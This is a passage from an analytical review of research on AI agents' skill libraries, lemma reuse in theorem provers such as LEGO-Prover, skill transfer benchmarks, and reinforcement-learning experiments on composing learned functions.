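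Phone agents show a similar drop. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7. The best result on single tasks was 93%, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 53% on multi-app tasks. A model that passes each part 93% of the time would complete about 53% of tasks with nine parts. The drop is therefore evidence of added difficulty from combining parts only if the multi-app tasks have fewer parts than that and those parts are no harder than the single tasks.

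## Reuse: a theorem prover and its library of lemmas

The joined web tasks tested whether agents can recombine skills they already have. Some agents also write new procedures and store them in a skill library for later tasks. If these procedures are skills and not task-specific routines, they should turn up in several tasks. Researchers have counted such reuse most thoroughly for LEGO-Prover, a theorem-proving system. Its developers credited its success to a growing library of reusable lemmas, but researchers who later counted found almost no lemma that appeared in two proofs.

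### Two processes and a shared store

A lemma is a small proved statement that helps to prove a larger one. The system in *LEGO-Prover* (2023) writes proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step, so false lemmas cannot enter the library. Its two processes, the prover and the evolver, run at the same time and share a store of proved lemmas, requests for lemmas, and problem statements.

The prover starts from a formal statement of a problem and a proof in ordinary language:

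1. A language model splits the proof into steps and suggests lemmas that might help. The suggestions go into the store as requests.
2. The prover searches the store for proved lemmas that resemble the requests or the problem, and shows a few of them to the model.
3. The model writes a full Isabelle proof. It can copy the retrieved lemmas, adapt them or write new ones.
4. Isabelle checks the result. Lemmas that pass go into the store, and those that fail become new requests.

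Meanwhile, the evolver enlarges the store. It tries to prove requested lemmas and prompts the model to make existing ones more widely useful, for example by replacing particular numbers with variables. A lemma that 3 × 5 is odd could become a lemma that the product of any two odd numbers is odd. Isabelle checks these lemmas too, and the evolver discards near-duplicates.

The developers tested LEGO-Prover on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, many from school mathematics competitions, divided equally into a validation set and a test set. With GPT-3.5 and 100 attempts per problem, it solved 57.0% of the validation set and 50.0% of the test set, compared with 48.0% and 45.5% for the best earlier system. It also produced 22,532 lemmas. In a shorter experiment on the validation set, removing the library lowered success from 50.4% to 47.1%, a difference of about eight problems. The developers took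 this as evidence that the lemmas helped.

That ablation also removed the evolver and much of the computation, so it could not show that the stored lemmas caused the difference in performance. The developers examined 135 solved problems and found that retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them, about half the time by direct copying. But a lemma that helped with one problem may never have helped with another.

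### Use and reuse

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) distinguished use from reuse. The prover uses a lemma if the lemma appears in one of its proofs, and reuses it if the lemma appears in two or more. They searched the developers' published logs, which cover 495 successful proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas in the library, 1,233 were shown to the model in a successful attempt. Only one appeared word for word in two proofs.

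They also searched for lemma names, in case the model had changed a comment or some spacing. Six names appeared in two proofs, and none appeared in three. But a shared name can exaggerate reuse. In one case, the model saw a lemma about the square of a + b and gave its name to a new lemma about (a − b)(a + c).

Reuse can also be direct or soft. In direct reuse, the prover copies a lemma unchanged into several proofs. In soft reuse, it adapts the lemma each time, much as a programmer might start from old code. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested for both by running LEGO-Prover with newer models. These are the results for direct use and reuse, added up over three runs:

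| Model | Share of test set | Successful proofs | Proofs using a lemma word for word | Proofs using a lemma's name | Lemmas reused word for word | Lemmas reused by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 189 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 43 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 21 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Even the one lemma reused by name did not appear in a finished proof, because LEGO-Prover's automatic corrections replaced the faulty step that used it.

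The zero counts for word-for-word reuse are weak evidence on their own, because GPT-4o-mini copied a lemma in only about four proofs per run, so the same lemma had little chance of appearing twice. The lemma names are more informative, because they appeared in about 16 proofs per run with only one repeat.

### Measuring soft reuse

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for adapted lemmas using an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. They split each lemma at its spaces and counted how many pieces they would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear within the proof. Extra text in the proof didn't count, since a proof normally contains more than one lemma.

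Suppose the lemma is `x ^ 2 + 1 > 0` and the proof contains `have y ^ 2 + 1 > 0 by simp`. The lemma has seven pieces, and only `x` has to change. The similarity is

1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86.

An exact copy scores 1. One real problem was to show that (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)…(2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴) equals 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸. One retrieved lemma gave the corresponding formula for any number of factors. The model's copy of it, with a new name and slightly different brackets, scored 0.96. Another lemma, k¹² = (k⁶)², scored about 0.70, although the proof did not use its method, and a largely irrelevant lemma scored 0.38. Isabelle proofs share many stock phrases, so a moderate score can be a coincidence.

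The researchers therefore compared the retrieved lemmas with two other pools. One contained lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written for the same set of problems but not shown to the prover. These were similar in style and subject, but the prover could not have copied them. The other contained unrelated human-written lemmas from a 2019 archive of Isabelle proofs.

Retrieved lemmas reached high scores in at least one proof more often than lemmas from either pool, which is evidence of soft use. This advantage disappeared when the researchers required a high score in at least two proofs, and retrieved lemmas did no better than lemmas the prover had never seen. The prover apparently adapted lemmas, but each for only one problem.

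The search for lemmas also limited reuse. For some problems, it returned only lemmas that no other problem received, so the prover could not have reused anything there.

### What produced the gain

If LEGO-Prover hardly reused its lemmas, something else must explain its higher scores. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose that it used more computation. They compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system in which a model turns the ordinary-language proof directly into an Isabelle proof and fixed rules repair small gaps. Earlier comparisons had given both systems the same number of attempts, but each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini, partly because the evolver ran in the background.

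| Model | Share of test set | Simpler baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

On the larger GPT-4o sample of 49 problems, LEGO-Prover solved an average of three more problems than the baseline when both had 50 attempts. At equal cost, LEGO-Prover could make only nine attempts, and its average lead fell to a third of a problem. With GPT-4o-mini, the baseline solved more problems even when both had the same number of attempts.

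Nine attempts might be too few for a library to become useful. To check this, the researchers also gave the baseline more attempts until it had cost about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the baseline still did about as well as LEGO-Prover or better. They could not afford the same test with o3-mini.

Comparing agents with and without a library on the same resources shows whether the library is worth building, but not whether the agent reuses lemmas, because building the library could use up whatever reuse saves. The 2024 study tested reuse more directly by giving each problem its own store. LEGO-Prover could still request, prove and adapt lemmas, but it could not pass them from one problem to another. On 12 problems, with GPT-4o-mini and 50 attempts per problem, this version solved one problem fewer than the original in each of two runs. The only retrieved lemmas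 that could have contributed to the original's proofs of the extra problems were the simplest ones, such as the fact that squares are never negative.

This ablation is better designed than the developers' own because it removes only sharing. However, it is too small to be conclusive, because one problem in 12 is about eight percentage points, more than the 3.3 points the developers had attributed to the library.

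TroVE, a system that builds a library of Python functions for mathematics questions, shows the same pattern. Its developers reported 20% accuracy, compared with 12% for a baseline without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025), Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave the baseline the same 15 model calls per question that TroVE used, and it reached 24%. TroVE scored 22% in their rerun and 25% after they corrected how it chose among its answers, which was not significantly better than the baseline. The 2024 study had found only three cases of function reuse in correct answers to 3,201 questions, and the reused functions all tested whether a number was prime or a perfect square.

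### How far the verdict reaches

The evidence against direct reuse in LEGO-Prover is strong, because several models and the original logs give the same result. The evidence against soft reuse is weaker, because the edit distance would miss a proof that borrowed a lemma's idea but expressed it in different words. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues consider such borrowing less likely to be useful, since the model is more likely to make a mistake the further it departs from checked text. The counts also cover only the prover's output, so they would miss cases where the evolver used a lemma from one problem to build a lemma for another.

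The samples for the stronger models were small, and all of these models are now old. The researchers also found that, in the GPT-4o and o3-mini runs, LEGO-Prover's code had given the evolver every test problem, including those outside the sample. They do not think this changed the conclusion, and the full GPT-4o-mini test did not have this fault.

The tasks may also have offered little to reuse. The miniF2F problems cover many subjects, and LEGO-Prover's developers noted that many are easy enough to solve without a stored lemma, so even an agent that could reuse lemmas would have little reason to. The 2024 study raises a similar doubt about TroVE's questions. The 2025 study recommends building an artificial test from a known library, where researchers would know in advance which lemmas should recur.

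### Later libraries that did reuse

In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with a newer theorem prover. They created families of theorems in which later ones build on lemmas from earlier ones. The system proved 19.8% of the theorems when it kept its library throughout and 7.3% when the researchers emptied the library before each theorem. This is good evidence that a prover can benefit from reusing lemmas when the tasks are designed to allow it.

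The gain was smaller on 744 existing competition-style theorems. A model that saw eight relevant proofs from its own library solved 53.4%, compared with 49.5% with no proofs and 49.6% with eight random ones. Each condition allowed one attempt, so the gain did not come from extra attempts, and the result with random proofs shows that it did not come from having just any examples.

Ye and colleagues also report that, over three runs, the model succeeded 351 times with the relevant proofs where it had failed without them, and that 322 of these successes did not copy a whole proof. This fits soft reuse but is weak evidence for it, because many of the 351 were probably due to chance. The overall gain was only about 87 successes, so the model must also have succeeded only without the library in about 264 cases.

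Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, counted lemmas directly. Their system, also called DreamProver, attempts a set of training problems and breaks the hard ones into smaller theorems. It then groups similar theorems, asks a model for a general lemma to cover each group, and drops lemmas it rarely uses. After five rounds, it works on new theorems with a fixed library of fewer than 100 lemmas. Xujie Si, who co-authored both re-examinations of LEGO-Prover, also worked on DreamProver.

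| Subject | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used on new theorems | New theorems proved | Proved with a library lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 26 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues call a lemma reused if it helps with at least one new theorem, which is a looser standard than appearing in two proofs. Some of the lemmas about inequalities also meet the stricter standard, because 35 lemmas were used across 71 proofs. The totals for the other two subjects are not enough to determine whether any of their lemmas do.

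The library also seems to have helped. On the 154 inequality problems, DreamProver solved 104 with its full library, 61 with a simpler library similar to LEGO-Prover's, and 55 with no library. Extra computation is a less likely explanation here than it was for LEGO-Prover. Hilbert, an earlier system using the same model, solved 89 of these problems, and the reported averages imply that DreamProver used about as many tokens as Hilbert, including those spent building the library. On the 43 combinatorics problems, DreamProver used about 40% more tokens in total than Hilbert, because the tokens spent building the library were spread over fewer problems.

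DreamProver's lemmas are mostly well-known theorems, such as standard inequalities that apply to many competition problems. In other fields, too, general tools are reused more often than specific ones. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that scientific agents often used tools for basic operations, such as unit conversions, between 10 and 50 times, while most tools made by earlier methods were used only once or twice. In robotics, where skills are pieces of control code, *SEAR* (2026) reports that Claude Opus made 660 imports of 202 different skills, although most of the skills in the libraries went unused.

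*Rtl2lean* (2026), which translates chip designs into a form suitable for proofs, gives a "reusable lemma ratio" of 80.2%, but this counts the lemmas available for reuse, not those that later proofs used. *VeriBase* (2026), a library for proving software correct, reports that 173 of 661 successful solutions cited a stored theorem. This is a minimum figure for use, and it does not show how many theorems served several tasks. In one clear case of reuse, a function for finding the largest number in a list came from a task about a crowded waiting room, and a model later used it and two related theorems in a task about overlapping intervals. Without the library, the model ran out of time.

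*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared whole libraries of formal mathematics. In four libraries written by AI, 37% to 61% of the text was in lemmas and definitions that the rest of the library used exactly once. In three written by people, the share was 31% to 43%. Two of the AI libraries fell within the human range. The other two had more single-use material, but they were younger than the main human library and may have had different purposes.

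Reuse does not guarantee better results either. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) examined office agents that can write their own tools. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 21 tools and used 12 of them in later tasks. But on tasks where agents used such tools, their average score was not detectably higher than with the command line alone.

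## Transfer: skills written from experience and then frozen

Theorem provers can store thousands of lemmas and reuse hardly any of them. Even a procedure that an agent does reuse may work only on tasks like the one it came from. In a stricter test, the agent writes procedures while it practises. These are then frozen, and the agent is given new tasks that need the same procedures in unfamiliar forms. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of ten models. Using procedures they had written themselves, most models improved on the tasks they had practised, but only one improved on the new tasks.

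### One family in six tasks

SkillEvolBench has 180 tasks in six environments: debugging code, calling web services, processing data, converting documents, summarising research, and handling email and calendars. Each environment has five families of tasks, and the six tasks in a family need the same underlying procedure. One family is about tracing an error to its root cause:

| Stage | Task | What it adds |
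|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fix an analytics service that sometimes returns server errors | The basic procedure |
| Learning | Stop users from bypassing a service's login check | Nothing crashes, so there is no error message to follow |
| Learning | Fix a report that treats timeouts as real zeros | The failure is silent |
| New: changed context | Finish a half-built feature | The request does not mention the bug that stands in the way |
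| New: shortcuts | Fix a tax calculation without patching individual states | A special case for each state could pass a shallow check |
| New: combination | Fix a blank profile page | The agent also has to restructure code and fix several files |

After a learning task, a program checks the work and gives feedback. In a separate call, the model can then write or revise a skill file, using a summary of the attempt and the feedback. Once the agent has finished all 15 learning tasks in an environment, Lei and colleagues freeze its library, so the agent can read the files but not change them. The agent starts the next environment with a new library.

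The combination tasks are held out, since the agent has practised the skills in separate families but not together. Hidden tests and trajectory checks screen for brittle solutions, such as constants copied into the code. Lei and colleagues also told the models that wrote the skills to expect misleading cases and to record general procedures instead of the fix for one task.

### What each control rules out

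A model may solve a new task without help from its skill library. Lei and colleagues therefore ran every task without skills to measure what the model can already do.

An agent might also benefit from past attempts even if no one turns them into skills. The raw-record control tests this by giving the agent shortened records of its three learning attempts in the same family. If the agent does as well with these records as with a skill file, writing the file has added nothing.

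Self-written skills may fail because the model wrote them badly or because it can't use any skill on these tasks. To help separate these explanations, some agents started with a human-written skill that covered the first learning task but left gaps for the agent to fill from experience. In one condition this skill stayed fixed, and in others the model revised it after failures or after every attempt.

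Finally, the agents repeated the learning tasks with the finished library. A gain on these repeated tasks but not on new ones suggests that the library holds fixes for particular tasks. Agents without skills did not repeat the tasks, so the comparison uses their first attempts.

### Old tasks and new ones

These are the success rates for models that wrote their own skills and revised them after failures:

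| Model | Learning tasks, no skills | Learning tasks, replay | New tasks, no skills | New tasks, with skills | Combination, no skills | Combination, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.9% | 48.9% | 37.8% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 40.0% | 32.2% | 31.1% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.8% | 46.7% | 38.9% | 40.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
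| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 31.1% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.4% | 48.9% | 34.4% | 31.1% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 43.3% | 42.2% | 36.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 53.3% | 35.6% | 32.2% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.6% | 33.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 32.2% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

On average, the success rate rose by 4.0 percentage points on the replayed tasks and fell by 2.6 on the new ones. The contrast is clearest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained 13.3 points on the replayed tasks and lost 3.4 on the new ones.

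Seven models also did worse on combination tasks with a fixed human-written skill, including Claude Opus 4.6, whose success rate fell from 30.0% to 20.0%.

### How much thirty tasks can show

There are only 30 combination tasks, one per family, and the percentages are consistent with one attempt per task. Opus 4.6's drop from 30.0% to 20.0% therefore means it solved six tasks instead of nine.

With self-written skills, no model's success rate on any one kind of new task changed by more than 16.7 points, and none of these changes is strong evidence about a single model. If skills made no difference, and a task whose result changed were equally likely to change either way, three changed results would all go in the same direction one time in four. For that probability to fall below 5%, at least six results would have to change, all in the same direction, which is a difference of 20 points on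 30 tasks.

Opus 4.6 also fell to 20.0% with self-written skills, but the two drops are not fully independent evidence because both are measured from the same run without skills. That run scored 30.0%, the highest of the ten models. If that score was lucky, both comparisons would show a drop even if the skills did no harm.

Pooling the models' results gives more evidence, with 300 attempts at combination tasks in each condition. The models solved 66 without skills, 63 with self-written skills revised after failures, and 57 with fixed human-written skills. The drop of three with self-written skills is far too small to show that they harm composition, and the drop of nine with human-written skills could also be chance.

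Some combination tasks were also too hard to be informative. No agent solved any of the five in the email and calendar environment under any condition, and the average for data processing was 4.5%. Low scores could also come from failures on the individual parts rather than special trouble combining skills. If the success rate on each part were 40%, about the average on the learning tasks, agents would complete two independent parts 16% of the time. Without skills, the models solved 22% of the combination tasks. This comparison is rough because the parts are not the learning tasks themselves.

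With self-written skills, successes on the shortcut tasks fell from 131 to 115 out of 300, which accounts for 16 of the 23 successes lost across all new tasks. Skills that the models wrote before attempting any task led to a similar result, with 113 successes, so learning from experience was probably not the cause. A stored procedure may make an agent less alert to a trap.

### Raw records and distilled skills

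Across all three kinds of new task, there are 900 attempts per condition:

| What the agent had | New tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records of past attempts | 338 | 37.6% |
| Human-written skill, revised after every attempt | 319 | 35.4% |
| Self-written skill, revised after every attempt | 316 | 35.1% |
| No skills | 312 | 34.7% |
| Human-written skill, revised after failures | 306 | 34.0% |
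| Human-written skill, fixed | 290 | 32.2% |
| Self-written skill, revised after failures | 289 | 32.1% |
| Self-written skill, written before any attempt | 289 | 32.1% |

If a fifth of the results changed by chance between two conditions, the difference between their totals would typically be about 13. The real uncertainty is larger, because all ten models attempted the same 90 tasks. The gap of 49 between raw records and self-written skills revised after failures is probably real. The gaps of 26 between raw records and no skills, and 22 between raw records and the best self-written skills, are weaker evidence of a real difference.

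Lei and colleagues conclude that the models lose useful details when they turn experience into skills. This is plausible, because an agent with the raw records can search them for details relevant to the new task, while a model writing a skill has to predict what later tasks will need. The skill writer also saw more events than the agent with the raw records, and any reasoning that the harness had recorded. For the raw-record control, a program removed the model's reasoning and kept only the first four and last eight events of each attempt, along with errors and test results.

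However, the agents with raw records had an advantage because the harness gave them records from the right family, while agents with a library had access to skills from every family in the environment. Agents often fail to recognise that a skill applies, so some of the gap may come from choosing skills rather than writing them. Giving each agent only the skill from the right family would separate these two causes.

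When Lei and colleagues required every revision to add a script, reference document or template, the skill libraries grew but success on new tasks did not reliably improve. Gemini 3 Flash solved 27.8% of the new tasks with skills it had written this way, and 35.6% without skills.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found the opposite result, with agents succeeding more often when given skills than when given records. They turned the same past attempts into either a skill file or a cleaned-up record, and compared both with an agent that had neither. Over 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill, 55.9% with the record and 59.1% with neither. The 6.06-point advantage of skills over records had a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 11.36.

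The two results conflict less than they seem to, because both the tests and the records differed. Jiang and colleagues collected attempts for each task and tested the skills on matched tasks, which is closer to the replay in SkillEvolBench than to its new tasks. Their records included long explorations and failed attempts, which is apparently why agents given the records ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% for agents given skills. The records in SkillEvolBench were heavily shortened.

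The effect of a skill also depends on whether the attempts it was written from succeeded. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of successes among the five source attempts. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, skills written from five successes raised the success rate compared with using no skills, and skills written from five failures lowered it. In SkillEvolBench, the models failed about 60% of the learning tasks without skills, so many of their skills probably came from failed attempts, although the skill writer also had the checker's feedback.

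### Skills made for the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models did much better with human-curated skills than with skills they wrote themselves. It tested seven models on 84 tasks, with up to five attempts per task in each condition. Curated skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 points, from 24.3% to 40.6% (figures rounded). In the five models that also wrote their own skills, self-written skills lowered the average by 1.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 improved slightly with its own skills, from 30.6% to 32.0%, but reached 44.5% with curated ones.

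The models in SkillsBench wrote their skills before attempting the task, so the result shows that they could not usefully write down what they already knew, but not whether they could learn from experience. In the closest SkillEvolBench condition, skills were also written before any attempt, and they too brought no average gain.

The large gain from curated skills partly reflects how well they fitted the tasks. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark, points out that contributors wrote the skills together with the tasks. One skill for comparing hedge-fund holdings includes a script for the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. A user would rarely find a skill that fits so closely, though it does not contain the answer. The largest gain, 51.9 points in healthcare, comes from only two tasks. In SkillEvolBench, where people wrote deliberately incomplete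 skills and tested them on different tasks, the average gain disappeared.

### Procedures saved as code

Agents can transfer their own procedures more successfully when the new tasks have the same structure. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 126 tasks that each repeat similar work for several items, such as analysing the history of several software projects. An agent could save a working sequence of tool calls as a small program and run it again on another item. The system tested each program before saving it and rejected any that failed or returned mostly empty fields.

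GPT-5.2 solved 114 tasks with saved programs and 109 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. On tasks it solved both ways, it used 79% fewer tokens with the saved programs.

Chen and colleagues also froze programs saved on easy tasks and gave them to agents working on hard ones. With these programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 21 hard tasks, up from 20, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 19, up from 16. Their token use fell by 19% and 41%, respectively. The programs are reusable skills, but the hard tasks are mainly longer versions of the easy ones, with five items and five tool calls per item instead of three of each. The experiment does not test whether agents can combine skills from different task families.

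A version in which saved programs could call one another comes closer to composition. In this version, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 96%. Chen and colleagues describe a task about dog breeds in which one program returned an empty field for a rare breed. The fault became visible only when the programs worked together, because the program that used this output expected text and crashed, which also stopped the program above it.

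### A library or plain context

A skill library may also be unnecessary if the agent can remember its earlier work. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields from easy to hard and gave agents feedback after every task. In three of the fields, it compared agents that started each task afresh, agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context, and agents that also maintained a skill library.

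Averaged over GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, the scores were 0.469 for a fresh start, 0.585 for plain context and 0.582 with a library. Experience therefore helped considerably, but the library added nothing over plain context on average. These averages cover only tasks with valid output in every condition. Including the other tasks hardly changes the comparison, with plain context at 0.569 and the library at 0.568.

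The average combines results that differ by type of task. On questions with one short correct answer, the library did better than plain context in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended questions judged against a list of criteria, plain context did better in five of six. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) similarly reports that learned skills help most with clear, repeatable workflows and can hurt on open-ended tasks.

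ContinualSkillBench gave agents feedback throughout, so it does not isolate transfer the way a test with a frozen library does. Agents could also improve by learning what kind of answer the checker accepts. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on short-answer healthcare questions rose from 0.321 to 0.857 both with and without a library, and some of that rise may come from learning the expected format.

### When supplied skills help

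The strongest evidence that skills can extend what an agent does comes from robotics. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) compares agents on 100 simulated robot-arm tasks. Its 250 skills are packages of robot-control models, vision tools and written guidance. In the main comparison, agents either controlled the arm directly or could control it only through a selected set of skills.

| Agent | Direct control | Skills only |
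|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% |

Kimi-K3 also gained 19 points. All four agents reached between 61% and 64% with skills, which suggests that the skills largely determined the result. They greatly helped the weaker agents but held back GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-6 Astra could also use direct control and ignore any of the skills, it succeeded on 85% of the tasks and used 14% fewer tokens than with direct control alone. The remaining gap of seven tasks could be chance.

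The agents received these skills ready-made, so the gains do not show that agents can turn experience into skills. Many of the packages also include trained robot-control models, which give an agent an ability that written advice alone could not.

### The model's skills and its notes

None of these experiments changes the model, so the results with skill libraries concern how well a model writes, chooses and follows notes. A model that writes poor instructions for another attempt may still be able to combine skills it acquired in training.

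Exchanging skill libraries between models can show whether poor results come from how the skills were written or how they were used. Chen and colleagues did this with four models on eight hard tasks. All four models solved every task with programs written by Claude. Gemini saved only 14.8% of its tokens with its own programs, but Claude saved 69.2% with Gemini's programs, so they were more useful than Gemini's own results suggested. In SkillEvolBench, each model wrote the skills it later used, so the benchmark's results do not separate poor writing from poor use.

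The condition without skills is a better guide to what the models can do by themselves. In that condition, the ten models solved 22% of the combination tasks in SkillEvolBench, but nobody knows which of the necessary skills they had learned in training or whether their training had included similar combinations.

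## Training: models whose component skills are known

Outsiders cannot see which combinations of skills a commercial model was trained on, so it may already have been trained on a combination that looks new. Researchers who train a model themselves can remove much of this doubt by teaching it single skills, choosing which combinations to include in further training, and testing it on the ones they left out. In such experiments, training on single skills has mostly done little to improve performance on combinations. Results conflict on whether a model must see worked examples of combinations before it can learn to form its own.

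### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to write what it wrote in successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in failed ones.

Researchers disagree about whether this training can create new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

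The main evidence for the second view comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a problem, and training raises this to 50%. With one attempt, the gap is 48 percentage points. With 200 attempts, the untrained model has a 98% chance of at least one success, so the gap shrinks to about 2 points. Several teams have found this pattern. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reply that these comparisons used problems the models could already solve, so training provided little incentive to learn anything new.

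Combining skills is a useful test case because researchers can check that a model has each skill before they train it on the combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), an early study, models trained on separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed one skill, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the training had to include some combinations.

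### String functions, alone and in pairs

To test this, Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names so that a model could not guess what they do. For example, `func_16` removes repeated neighbouring characters, and `func_15` puts brackets around every character. To work out `func_15(func_16("aab"))`, the model has to start with the inner function:

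1. `func_16` turns aab into ab.
2. `func_15` turns ab into «a»«b».

Applying the functions in the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», because the brackets separate the two a's and leave no repeats to remove. A model that applies only one of the functions also gets the wrong answer.

The training had two stages. First, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of single functions and had it work out their outputs. They kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts, and trained the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples, so that it had to learn what each function name meant. In the second stage, with the code still hidden, they divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other. The model had therefore learned every function in the test but had not been trained to combine those functions.

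| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Next-token training on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on problems that combine two functions also raised accuracy on problems that combine four, from about 1% to 15%. The next-token version trained the model over several rounds to reproduce its own correct answers to the same two-function problems.

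The kind of mistake changed too. Another language model classified the answers to three-function problems. The starting model and the two less successful versions ignored the combination in more than half of their answers, for example by analysing only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most remaining errors were mistakes within a single function. This is better evidence of composition than the score alone, because a model that had only become more accurate at single functions would still skip some functions.

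The skill is far from complete. If errors are independent, a 64% success rate on pairs implies 80% per function, which predicts 51% for three functions and 41% for four. The actual rates were much lower. Longer strings may explain some of the shortfall, since the model first practised on inputs of three to ten characters, and functions such as `func_15` pass much longer ones to the next function.

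Yuan and colleagues also tested whether composition carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills but had no second-stage training solved 17% of three-number puzzles. This rose to 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and to 35% after reinforcement learning on a mixture of single functions and pairs. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no Countdown training failed completely.

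The 20% result shows that reinforcement learning in general explains little of the gain. The model might have carried over an ability to combine skills, or a simpler habit of continuing until every part of a problem is done. Such a habit would also explain why the model stopped ignoring functions.

On problems with five functions, the gap between the trained model and the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning only makes common solutions more common. It does not show that the starting model could never have solved these problems, because even a thousand attempts can miss a very low success rate.

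### Practising the parts or the whole

He and colleagues, whose dependency graphs describe how skills feed into one another, trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on tasks that combine several operations. Both copies trained for the same number of steps. The training problems ranged in size from 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30.

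| Shape of task | After practice on single operations | After practice on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain (repeated insertion) | Slightly better on composed tasks | Better on both kinds of task |
| Multi-skill chain (insertions and deletions) | Little or no better on composed tasks | Clearly better on composed tasks, and about as good on single ones as the other copy |
| Branch-merge graph (building a segment tree) | Little better than before, with accuracy soon near zero as size grew | Much better, but with a steep decline as size grew |

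The last row is the most informative because every version of the model was nearly perfect on the single operations, so missing skills cannot explain the failures. In the multi-skill chains, the copy trained on single operations also stayed close to the untrained model as the number of switches between insertion and deletion rose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same general pattern on these chains.

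A composed task contains several operations, so the second copy got more practice at each operation in the same number of training steps. This weakens the comparison, but less so for segment trees, where the models had little left to learn about the single operations.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with an upper limit on failure:

chance of failing a composed task ≤ C × error rate on single tasks.

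The factor C measures how well single-task practice covers the situations in a composed task, where a situation is the skill to use next and its input. Each situation has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to occur in a correct run divided by its share of the single-task examples. C is the largest of these ratios. If a task has ten steps and practice covers its situations in exactly the right proportions, C is 10. A model with a 1% error rate on single tasks then fails on at most 10% of composed tasks. This tenfold increase reflects compounding errors, since each step is another chance to fail.

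Shifted inputs can raise C much further. Suppose every ten-step task includes one awkward situation that makes up 0.5% of the single-task examples. C is then 1/0.005 = 200. A model that always fails in that situation and is otherwise perfect has an error rate of 0.5% on single tasks, but it fails every ten-step task.

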